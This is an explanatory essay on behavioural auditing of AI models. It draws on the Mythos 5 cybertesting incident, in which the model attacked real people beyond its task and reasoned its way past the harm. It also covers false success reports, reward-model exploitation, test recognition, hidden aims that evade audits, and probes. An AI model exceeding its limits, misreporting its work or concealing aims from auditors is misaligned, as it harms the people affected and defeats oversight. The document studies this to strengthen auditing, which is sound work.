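Auditors can avoid simulation by studying real sessions after release, as Transluce did with coding agents. The situations, scaffold and safeguards are then real, but the results come too late to inform the decision to release the model. Even real requests can look like a test to a model. When Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models harmful requests that people had once sent to a chatbot, the models' output mentioned the possibility of a test about 1% of the time.

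## Whether behaviour can reveal motives or rule out hidden aims

Suppose one of the 21 confirmed false claims in the invented audit was the model telling its user that all the tests had passed when one had failed. Reviewers can establish that the claim was false by comparing it with the test results. They would need more evidence to say why the model made it, and a different kind of evidence to rule out a hidden aim that would lead the model to do something worse.

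The transcript alone can't show why the model wrote the sentence. The model may have misread the results, it may have learned in training that cheerful reports earn high scores, or it may have been trying to stop the user from looking closely at the code. Any of these would produce the same sentence. A motive here means whatever in the model's workings led to the behaviour and would lead to it again in similar circumstances, whether or not feelings are involved. The motive matters in practice because clearer error messages would fix a misreading but wouldn't stop a model from trying to avoid inspection.

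### Replaying a transcript with different facts

An auditor can test an explanation of a model's behaviour by checking what it predicts. Suppose a model reports success when its results show a failure. If it misread the results, it should stop making the false claim once the failure is impossible to miss. To test this, the auditor can return to the moment before the report, make the failure message clearer, and let the model continue. The auditor should change only one thing, because if they also mentioned that a colleague would check the work, either change could explain an improvement.

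The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used replays of this kind to investigate why Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during its July 2026 cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The definition of alignment that AISI (2026) uses requires a model to reliably act as intended and respect its limits. By that definition, this behaviour was a failure of alignment whatever the motive.

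The obvious explanation is that the model made an honest mistake, because it had written that its targets were simulated. In the four earlier incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, Claude had been falsely told that it was in a simulation without internet access. AISI, however, had deliberately switched on internet access.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and added facts suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then resumed the task for up to 50 turns, using a simulator to supply the results of the model's actions so that nothing could reach the outside world. Separately, they asked the model about the target and the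 limits of its task.

This evidence should have stopped the model if it was attacking because it mistook its target for a simulation. After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even after 16 additions, it attacked in every run. An honest mistake therefore seems a poor explanation, at least if the model's answers reflect what it understood from the summary.

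The researchers then added a section that told the model not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is far fewer than before, when it attacked in every run, but still worrying given the explicit ban. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 30%. The ban changed the model's behaviour much more than did the facts that made the attack wrong. This fits a model that tries to complete its task by any means not expressly forbidden better than it fits one that aimed to hurt the target.

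In the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues added growing random selections of facts, rather than strictly changing one fact at a time, and averaged the results. This tests whether the evidence as a whole made a difference but shows less about which facts changed the model's answers. The summary presumably still described the planned attack, so the new facts contradicted the text around them, and the model sometimes reasoned about the contradiction. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that limits on a task usually come from the system message or the user, and a model might take a ban from either more seriously.

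### What the replays left unexplained

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 used "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion would let it carry on. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often models used them when asked whether the target was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the target's owner was an AI agent because the code repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated.

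That last finding is weaker than it looks, because the target was real and people who argue for a true conclusion have less need for bad arguments. A stronger test would use a target that really was simulated, in a task that would be harder to complete if the model believed this. If the model then made mistakes in the other direction, motivated reasoning would be by far the best explanation.

Inattention could also explain part of the behaviour. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A direct question makes a model consider something it may never have considered while working. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they saw a clear gap between answers and actions in three models instead of six. Replaying a run, asking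 the model the question and then letting it resume the task would help to distinguish a model that ignores its own conclusion from one that hadn't reached it.

The researchers suspect that training which favours finishing tasks led to both the attacks and the bad arguments, but they call their evidence for this relatively indirect, and they lacked information about how the models were trained. They also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which they could not independently verify.

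The same team ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never attempted the final stage of an attack, so an auditor who counted only those attempts would give them identical records. In their written reasoning, however, Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. If those reasons are genuine, removing the obstacles should make GPT-5.5 more dangerous and leave Opus 5.5 much as it was. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attempted the final stage in 7% and 32% of runs, respectively, which is consistent with greater ability having removed some of the obstacles. But GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate is hard to interpret.

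The team also could not explain why newer Claude models attack less. The share of runs that reached the final stage fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, but the newer models also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. Either better values or better recognition of tests would produce this fall.

### Two models with the same record

The difficulty with GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 becomes much worse when a model has a reason to conceal what it would do. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one throughout an audit leaves the same record as a model without one.

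In terms of probability, if the two models would produce any given set of transcripts with equal probability, then

P(transcripts | concealed aim) / P(transcripts | no such aim) = 1

The auditor multiplies the odds by this ratio, as with s/f for a flag, so if the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same no matter how many transcripts the auditor reads.

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural testing sufficient to show that a model has a certain capability or to put limits on its bias, but insufficient to show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive. They are concerned that laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that hidden objectives and deception are absent. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party cannot repeat the check or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

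Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had reached a similar view two years earlier in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They begin with capabilities. A model that completes a task can do it, so an evaluation sets a lower bound on what the model can do, but a failed attempt doesn't set an upper bound, because someone else may find a better way to use the model. On one test of exploiting a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded in 5% of cases. With a new scaffold, it succeeded in 71% of cases on a single attempt and in all cases when given several attempts.

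They find a similar asymmetry when testing what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A honeypot is a situation in which a model appears to have a chance to do harm without being caught. If the model takes the chance, it has shown that it is misaligned. If it doesn't, it may be well behaved, or it may have recognised the trap. Evaluators who worry about criminals misusing a model only have to be better than those criminals at drawing out its abilities, but evaluators who worry about the model's own aims may have to be better at this than the model itself.

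Good behaviour cannot prove that a model has no hidden aim, because a model could in principle conceal one perfectly. Whether good behaviour is evidence at all depends on how likely a model with such an aim would be to reveal it. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that honeypots can never provide robust evidence of alignment, but the possibility of perfect concealment does not support a claim that strong.

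### What a clean audit is worth

Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden aim of some stated kind, and let d be the probability that the audit would expose such an aim if it existed. If a model without the aim always passes, then by Bayes' rule

probability after a clean audit = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here is the result for a starting probability of 5%, which is chosen only for illustration:

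| Chance that the audit would expose the aim | Probability of the aim after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% |
| 70% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 0% | 5.0% |

An audit that would nearly always expose the aim gives strong reassurance, though not proof, while one that would expose it 30% of the time gives little. The argument from identical records applies to the bottom row, and it is correct there. People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree completely about a particular audit, because they disagree about d, the probability that the audit would expose the aim.

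The main reason to think that d could be high is that concealment may be hard to keep up. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing its hidden aim in each run, and the runs were independent, an audit of 2,000 runs would have an 86% chance of exposing it. But slips may not be independent. A model that reliably recognises tests, and acts on its aim only elsewhere, would never slip in a test, so running more tests would not expose it.

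An auditor who doesn't know which of these is right should be careful about counting clean audits. Suppose there is a 5% probability that a hidden aim exists, and that if it does, the audit is equally likely to have a 95% chance of exposing it or no chance at all. One clean audit lowers the probability that the aim exists to 2.7%. A second audit of the same kind lowers it only to 2.6%, because an aim that escaped the first was probably one that such audits can't detect. If the two audits' failures were unrelated, the probability would drop to 1.4%. A clean result from a different method is therefore much stronger additional evidence than one from a repeated audit.

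### Measuring the chance of detection

Researchers can estimate d by giving a model a hidden aim and seeing whether auditors find it. In the best-known exercise of this kind, an auditing game published in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it. The fourth team could only query the model and read its replies, and did not find it.

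Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as evidence that auditors need to look inside models. The result supports giving auditors more access, but the successful teams could search the training data as well as examine the model's internals, so it doesn't show how much the internals contributed. The game also had only four teams. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the team that could only query the model would still have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed.

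Later results show that an auditor limited to queries can still find planted behaviour. In the AuditBench experiments, an automated auditor that saw only the model's output found it 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58.0% of the time with the best extra tool. With these rates as values of d, an audit that found nothing would lower a 5% probability to 3.3% and 2.2% respectively.

Both figures are rough guides at best. AuditBench's models had only learned not to confess to a habit, which is much easier than planning around an audit. A model that strategically concealed a harmful aim could be harder to catch than any of them. Researchers can't collect a sample of such models to find out, so auditors are least able to measure the value of d that is most relevant.

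### What examining internals adds

A model's outputs do not show everything that happens in the computation that produces them. Seth and Sankarapu describe a study of reasoning models in which an internal signal of the intention to refuse a request was strong for much of the reasoning, then fell sharply just before the answer. Someone who read only the answer would see that the model complied, but not that it had been close to refusing.

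That study found the signal with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Another study trained probes to tell honest replies from strategically deceptive ones. In realistic scenarios where a model had something to conceal, the probes caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones. If results like these held for real hidden aims, they would raise d substantially.

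Each problem that affects judges also affects probes in some form. Probes learn from labelled examples, so someone must first produce deceptive replies, and a probe may miss deception that looks different inside the model. If only one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 97% of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged about 1% of honest ones would be right in only about 9% of its flags. A probe that recognises deception as it happens may also find nothing in a model whose aim is dormant during the audit.

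Another difficulty is that a probe may respond to something that tends to accompany deception, such as an awkward topic, rather than to deception itself. Researchers can test for this with activation patching, in which they copy part of the model's internal activity from one run into another and see whether the output changes. Like AISI's replays, patching changes one thing to check whether the behaviour depends on it, but it makes the change inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu want developers to give outside evaluators this kind of evidence, along with probes and comparisons of a model before and after training.

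They also accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question. Models store more features than they have neurons (superposition), so a single neuron may help represent many unrelated features. Sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate the features, have done worse on some practical tasks than linear probes, or even than random baselines. No kind of tool helped much with the hardest AuditBench models.

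The argument from identical records also applies here. A model with a hidden aim and a model without one must differ internally, since they would act differently in some situation, but today's tools may not be able to measure the difference. Examining internals makes undetected concealment less likely, but not impossible. A more immediate obstacle for outside auditors is that the best probe results required the model's parameters and internal activity, which these auditors usually can't obtain.

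### Anthropic's argument that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model used only inside the company, argues in detail that misalignment is absent, without claiming to prove it. The report defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person with full understanding would find it unethical, illegal or otherwise objectionable. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the definition adds that "misaligned computation need not be observable." Anthropic therefore has to argue for the absence of something that might never appear in a transcript.

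The Risk Report distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model across a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears in circumstances narrow enough for training and testing to miss. It calls unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely", on four grounds. It says that Anthropic's experience with its earlier models and the results of its alignment assessment each make such misalignment unlikely. It says that Anthropic's experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models and its review of how it trained the present ones each make it only "somewhat unlikely".

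The assessment's argument is that pervasive misalignment would have many opportunities to show itself in a large set of tests, so a clean result should be strong evidence against it, provided that the model couldn't hide it. Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately evade oversight. The models did poorly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at selected moments.

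thezvi thinks that this claim is probably true for now but doubts the evidence for it, which comes from tests. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise those tests and underperform on them. Barnett and Thiergart discuss one response, which is to train a model directly on the skill in question so that it has to show its full ability. They expect this to work where people can supply examples to train on, and to fail for skills that go beyond anything humans can demonstrate.

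Much of the argument depends on the claim that the model can't hide misalignment, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. If a model can hide misalignment, its clean assessment and the good record of similar earlier models are both weak evidence that it is aligned. Suppose each would cut the odds of severe misalignment to a fifth of their previous value if models can't hide it, and would leave the odds unchanged if they can. If models can't hide it and the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they would cut the odds to a twenty-fifth. But if there is a 20% chance that a severely misaligned model could hide it, they would cut the odds only to about a quarter (0.8 × 1/25 + 0.2 ≈ 0.23).

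The relevant figure is the chance for a dangerously misaligned model, though 20% may seem high for current models in general. thezvi makes the same point about awareness of testing: the Risk Report says this awareness only partly undermines its assessments, but thezvi thinks it undermines them much more when the model is dangerous. A harmless model that recognises a test has little to conceal, so d has to be estimated for models that have something to conceal.

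The hidden aim in Seth and Sankarapu's argument also falls mostly outside Anthropic's strongest claim. A model that behaves well whenever it might be in a test, and badly when it is confident that it isn't, has context-dependent misalignment. The Risk Report claims only that the expected harm from this misalignment is low, and it makes that claim with less confidence. It also lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. thezvi objects that context-dependent misalignment may be at least as dangerous as the pervasive kind, and considers the arguments about it fairly weak.

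AISI's replays suggest that misalignment can also escape notice without any covert capability. A model that convinces itself that nothing is at stake can mislead a monitor without trying to, as Mythos 5 would probably have done in the most serious of Anthropic's own incidents. Tests of whether a model can deliberately hide its reasoning wouldn't measure this. AISI's incident came too late for the Risk Report, which had a cut-off date of July 15.

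METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, not that Anthropic's training had made them safe or that its safeguards would stop them. They judged the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

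These two judgements are consistent. A catastrophe requires a model that both could and would cause one, so limited ability is enough to keep the risk low even if nobody knows what the model would do. On what the model would do, Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk had there been one. In terms of the formula, they did not think anyone had shown d to be high. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

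METR's reason for agreeing depends on an upper limit to the model's capability, and testing finds lower limits more easily than upper ones. It is probably still stronger than the evidence about alignment. Developers and customers try to get the best performance they can from models on a huge range of work, so many people looking for hidden ability would have to miss a large amount of it, whereas perhaps only a few auditors would have to miss a hidden aim. But developers are working hardest to increase capability, and Anthropic warns that both capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. METR's reason will therefore weaken with each more capable model unless the evidence about alignment also improves.

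## Reporting the scope and limits of the findings

A safety report can reach the right conclusion without giving readers enough evidence to accept it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but largely because of evidence that had come out since, including the results of its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the Risk Report alone. One fault METR found was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey.

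Most readers of an audit report can't run their own tests or wait for later evidence, so the report has to state what the auditor counted, out of how many cases, and under what conditions.

### What a report should contain

The table lists the contents of a sound report in order, with the mistake that each item helps readers avoid.

| The report gives | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The claim, in a sentence that names the behaviour and the setting | Taking a finding about one behaviour as a verdict on the whole model |
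| The category's rule, with an example that counts and a near miss that doesn't | Guessing what the label means from its name |
| The model version, scaffold and safeguards | Applying the result to a different system |
| How the auditor chose the cases | Reading the result of a search as a rate in ordinary use |
| Counts with their denominators | Comparing a rate per message with a rate per session |
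| The judge's error rates, and the known cases they came from | Assuming that the judge misses nothing |
| Flags and confirmed instances, stated separately | Treating an accusation as a finding |
| An interval, and the population it covers | Mistaking chance variation for a real difference |
| Signs that the model suspected a test | Assuming that it would act the same way in use |
| What the auditor did not test | Taking silence about a behaviour as a clean result |
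| What would make the result lapse | Relying on the result after the system has changed |

The following is an example report on the invented audit. It assumes, as before, that four scenarios produced all 21 false claims, that the auditor tested the judge on 50 false reports and 500 honest ones, that reviewers read 400 of the unflagged transcripts, and that the model suspected a test in half of its runs. The details of the model and its tools are also invented.

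> In tasks that the auditor set, the model sometimes told its user that a task was done when it was not. A transcript counts if it contains such a claim, even if the model later corrects itself. For example, "all tests pass" counts if the model writes it after a test has failed, but not if the model never ran the tests and they do pass. The auditor tested version 2.1 of the model, in a scaffold that let it edit files and run tests, with the developer's content filter off. The auditor wrote 200 scenarios, favouring tasks that the model was likely to fail, and ran each one 10 times. The judge flagged 60 of the 2,000 transcripts. On known cases, it had flagged 45 of 50 false reports and 10 of 500 honest ones. Reviewers confirmed 21 of the 60 flags, which is 1.05% of all transcripts. They also read a random 400 of the 1,940 unflagged transcripts and found no false claims, but the judge could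 still have missed about 15. All 21 false claims came from 4 scenarios, in which the model made one in about half of its runs. Across a wider population of similar scenarios, the rate is probably between 0.4% and 2.6%. The model suspected it was being tested in 1,000 runs, which contained 5 of the 21 false claims. The auditor did not investigate why the model made false claims, and did not test longer tasks, other scaffolds or other kinds of deception. The result no longer applies if the developer updates the model or a user gives it different tools.

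The report is only about 250 words long, so length is no excuse for leaving these things out of a summary.

The near miss is included because another auditor could reasonably have counted it. In its study of coding sessions, Transluce generally counted an agent as overselling if it said that something worked without having checked. That rule would probably give a count higher than 21 on the same 2,000 transcripts, and a reader who saw only the two rates might conclude that the model had got worse.

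A report needs to give the exact version tested, because the product can change during the test. While Tuzhykov was studying a commercial message-screening service, its maker released new versions almost daily. Tuzhykov ran all three main rounds of testing on one day and published the release identifier. The maker's published description covered a different version. Even with the release held fixed, the decision differed between rounds in 3.2% of cases.

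Fewer published audits say when their results lapse, but the case for doing so is strong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and people change how they use them. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. That seems better than an expiry date, which could pass when nothing has changed or still be months away when a major update arrives. However, it works only if the developer announces its updates, since an outside auditor often has no other way to learn about them.

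### Three sentences the evidence does not support

People who hear about the invented audit at second hand might come across any of the following sentences.

If an audit finds that a model reported unfinished tasks to its user as done in 21 of 2,000 test runs, the audit report can state that count and add that the audit did not establish why. Calling the model "deceptive" would go beyond this evidence, because it attributes a general trait to the model on the basis of 21 runs. It also implies that the model meant to mislead, which a transcript alone cannot establish.

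The sentence "3% of its answers are false" contains at least four errors. The 3% is the share of transcripts that the judge flagged, and reviewers rejected 39 of the 60 flags. A transcript may contain dozens of answers. The judge checked only for false reports about the model's own work, so a wrong date in a history lesson would not have counted. "Its answers" refers to everything the model does for anyone, but the audit covered only 200 scenarios. A better version is: "Reviewers confirmed a false claim of success in 21 of 2,000 transcripts (about 1%) from scenarios that the auditor wrote. The rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower."

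"No sabotage was found, so it is safe" is the worst of the three statements, because the judge's rubric covered only false claims of success. The correct statement is "The audit did not test for sabotage." It belongs in the report because many readers will otherwise assume that a safety audit covers sabotage.

### How to word a clean result

Suppose the auditor had also given the judge a rubric for sabotage, and that reviewers had confirmed none of its flags. The report then needs to say how common sabotage could still be. If a share p of runs contains sabotage and the judge catches a share s of those, each run has a chance of s × p of producing a case for reviewers to confirm. Replacing p with s × p in the rule of three gives an upper limit of

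p ≈ 3/(n·s)

For 2,000 independent runs, the limit is 0.17% if the judge catches 90% of sabotage, 0.3% if it catches half, and 1.5% if it catches a tenth. If the ten runs of each scenario merely repeat one another, these limits are about ten times as high. The judge's measured sensitivity of 90% is no help here because it came from false claims of success, and sabotage may be much harder to spot. Until someone has tested the judge on known cases of sabotage, the report should give the limit as a conditional:

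> Reviewers confirmed no sabotage in 2,000 runs. If the judge catches at least half of sabotage cases and the runs are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the sabotage rate is 0.3% for runs like these. The audit provides little evidence about rarer sabotage, sabotage in other situations, or sabotage that the model would avoid if it suspected a test.

The report should also say how many flags the reviewers rejected. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts should raise about 40 false alarms in 2,000. If it raised none, the most likely explanations are that it is much less prone to false alarms on sabotage or that it isn't working.

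Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of 481 million transcripts found "no other cases of similar or worse severity" besides the four the company already knew about. This careful wording allows for less severe incidents. Anthropic also listed the kinds of record it had searched, described what each stage looked for, and said that the assessment left out the incident in AISI's testing.

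Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts. This shows why auditors should report how they selected transcripts alongside how many they searched. A reader who knew only the number would have had no reason to ask about the transcripts left out.

### Giving precision when the base rate is unknown

Reviewers checked all 60 flags in the invented audit and found that 21 were correct, a precision of 35%. A firm that uses the same judge on its own transcripts can't assume the same precision, because precision depends on how common false claims are in those transcripts. The auditor can instead report precision at several assumed rates of false claims, so that each reader can use the most suitable one.

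| Assumed base rate | Best estimate of precision | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 2% |
| 1% | 31% | 18% |
| 3% | 58% | 40% |
| 10% | 83% | 71% |

The best estimates use the judge's measured error rates. The cautious estimates use the worse end of each rate's interval from the test on known cases (a sensitivity of 79% and a false-positive rate of 3.6%). Both rates are unlikely to be that bad at once, so the last column is closer to a lower bound than to a likely value.

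Tuzhykov reports results similarly. For social engineering, the cautious estimate of precision is 8.3% at a base rate of 1%, 32.1% at 5% and 49.9% at 10%.

A firm can estimate which row applies to it by having people check some of its flags. If 3 of the first 30 were correct, the precision of 10% would suggest a base rate of about 0.25%. Thirty flags give only a rough estimate, but that would be enough to rule out the bottom row.

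### What existing guidance asks for

Medicine has already dealt with most of these problems. STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, was first published in 2003, and its 2015 version has 30 items. Researchers have to report how they selected patients, how they determined who had the disease, and whether they set the threshold for a positive result in advance. They then compare the test's results with the patients' true condition and give a confidence interval for each measure of accuracy. They also report how severe the disease was in patients who had it and what other conditions the rest had. For an AI judge, the equivalents are how blatant the known false reports were and how suspicious the honest ones looked.

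STARD addresses whether the people who decided on a patient's true condition had seen the test result, a point that audit reports could easily miss. In the invented audit, reviewers presumably knew that the judge had flagged all 60 transcripts, which might have made them more likely to agree with it. The auditor could have mixed the 60 with unflagged transcripts and hidden the judge's verdicts. If not, the auditor should say so in the report.

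The 2025 STREAM standard covers reports on whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It calls for developers to report a sample test item, the scoring method, the version tested, and results with a measure of uncertainty. It also calls for them to describe how the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance, since testers who didn't try hard enough would underestimate a dangerous ability. Auditors of propensity risk the opposite error, because pushing hard for a behaviour can produce it in a model that would rarely show it otherwise. They also need to report how hard they pushed.

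NIST's guidance is the most useful of these on intervals. It distinguishes performance on the questions tested from performance on the wider population of similar questions, so auditors who follow it have to state which of the two an interval describes.

Brundage and colleagues ask for a standard report that covers the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The list doesn't include counts, intervals or a judge's error rates, so an auditor would have to report them under the reasoning. Their main contribution is the level of assurance, which indicates how much the auditor had to rely on the company's word.

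Brundage and colleagues define four levels of auditing. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly discuss a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the company. At the top level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of leading models. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and say that the top two are not yet feasible. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to do more of this work if companies adopt it. The paper acknowledges this kind of conflict of interest and calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties.

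A level of assurance does not measure the quality of the test. An auditor could have full access to a company's records and still use a judge that misses half of the false claims. A well-tested judge is also of little use if the company chose which transcripts it would read. Readers need to know both the level of assurance and the quality of the test, and at present an auditor would have to combine these documents to report both. The auditor would also have to report whether the model might have behaved differently because it was being tested. STARD has no reason to cover this, since a tumour doesn't change in response to an upcoming scan.

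### Redactions and vetoes

An auditor's access to information and freedom to publish limit a finding as much as the choice of scenarios does. Jurkovic and colleagues state these limits at the start of their October review. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

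The veto didn't stop METR from publishing harsh criticism. Reviews that the public never hears about are a greater danger. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a reviewer approves a sound safety report 80% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time. An approval then doubles the odds that the report is sound, even if the company could have blocked a bad review. But suppose the company quietly commissions three independent reviews and publishes only one that approves. It will get at least one approval for 99% of sound reports and 78% of unsound ones, so the published approval raises the odds by only about a quarter.

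Announcing a review before it begins lets readers notice if it never appears. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor.

Anthropic has since given up the veto, at least for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a six-member METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic cannot block the team from publishing its conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out.

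Redactions alone can remove much of the evidence from a published audit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret.

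METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, shows that an evaluator can disagree with a company under such terms. METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers can see the disagreement but are less able to judge who is right.

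METR has told readers in several ways how much redactions matter. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated in one sentence that no redacted material was important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. In a review of a report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on unpublished evidence, and it assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. In an updated review of the February Risk Report, METR (2026) listed unpublished material it had drawn on from earlier work, including five redacted passages and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. These disclosures show readers which conclusions depend on METR's word, although readers still cannot check the evidence themselves.

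### The case for secrecy and the reply

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power or training. It said the November redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. On December 4, it gave the same reason in a letter to a UK House of Commons committee that had asked about the redactions. In the letter, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, said the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

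Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had already argued for more openness in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust an evaluator's judgement on difficult scientific questions, which they can avoid only if they can read the evidence themselves. Publication would also make it easier to tell demanding evaluators from friendly ones. In its statement about the November assessment, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This supports Cotra's argument, because a summary of the evaluator's conclusions is a poor substitute for evidence that ambiguous.

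Anthropic and Cotra also disagree about how much competitors should see. Anthropic redacts evidence partly because rivals could use it to move faster. Cotra wants rivals to see more, because companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail to copy those methods. Both could be right about different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's reasoning supports hiding ways to train a model faster, while Cotra's supports publishing ways to catch a model lying about its work so that other companies can imitate them.

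For a behavioural audit, that distinction favours publishing most of the checklist. Knowing that a judge flagged 60 of 2,000 transcripts and that reviewers confirmed 21 would hardly help a rival build a better model. There is a stronger case for keeping scenario texts secret, because a developer could train on them and spoil the test, and a few could be dangerous in themselves. The auditor can still describe how many there were and how they were chosen. Cotra concedes that full openness is impossible in practice, and METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in had an appendix on its methods but left out the prompts.

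Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies publish a redacted report and give the full version to their boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. That would help in a case like the November one, where the public version omits most of the best evidence. It would be less helpful to someone who distrusts the company's board as well as its managers.

### OpenAI's pilots and the dispute with Apollo

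In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced in November gives them less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list.

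One of the pilots is about behavioural audits themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The staff will see the full written reasoning of a handful of models, a selection of the tests, and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will follow the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 disclosure standard and publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

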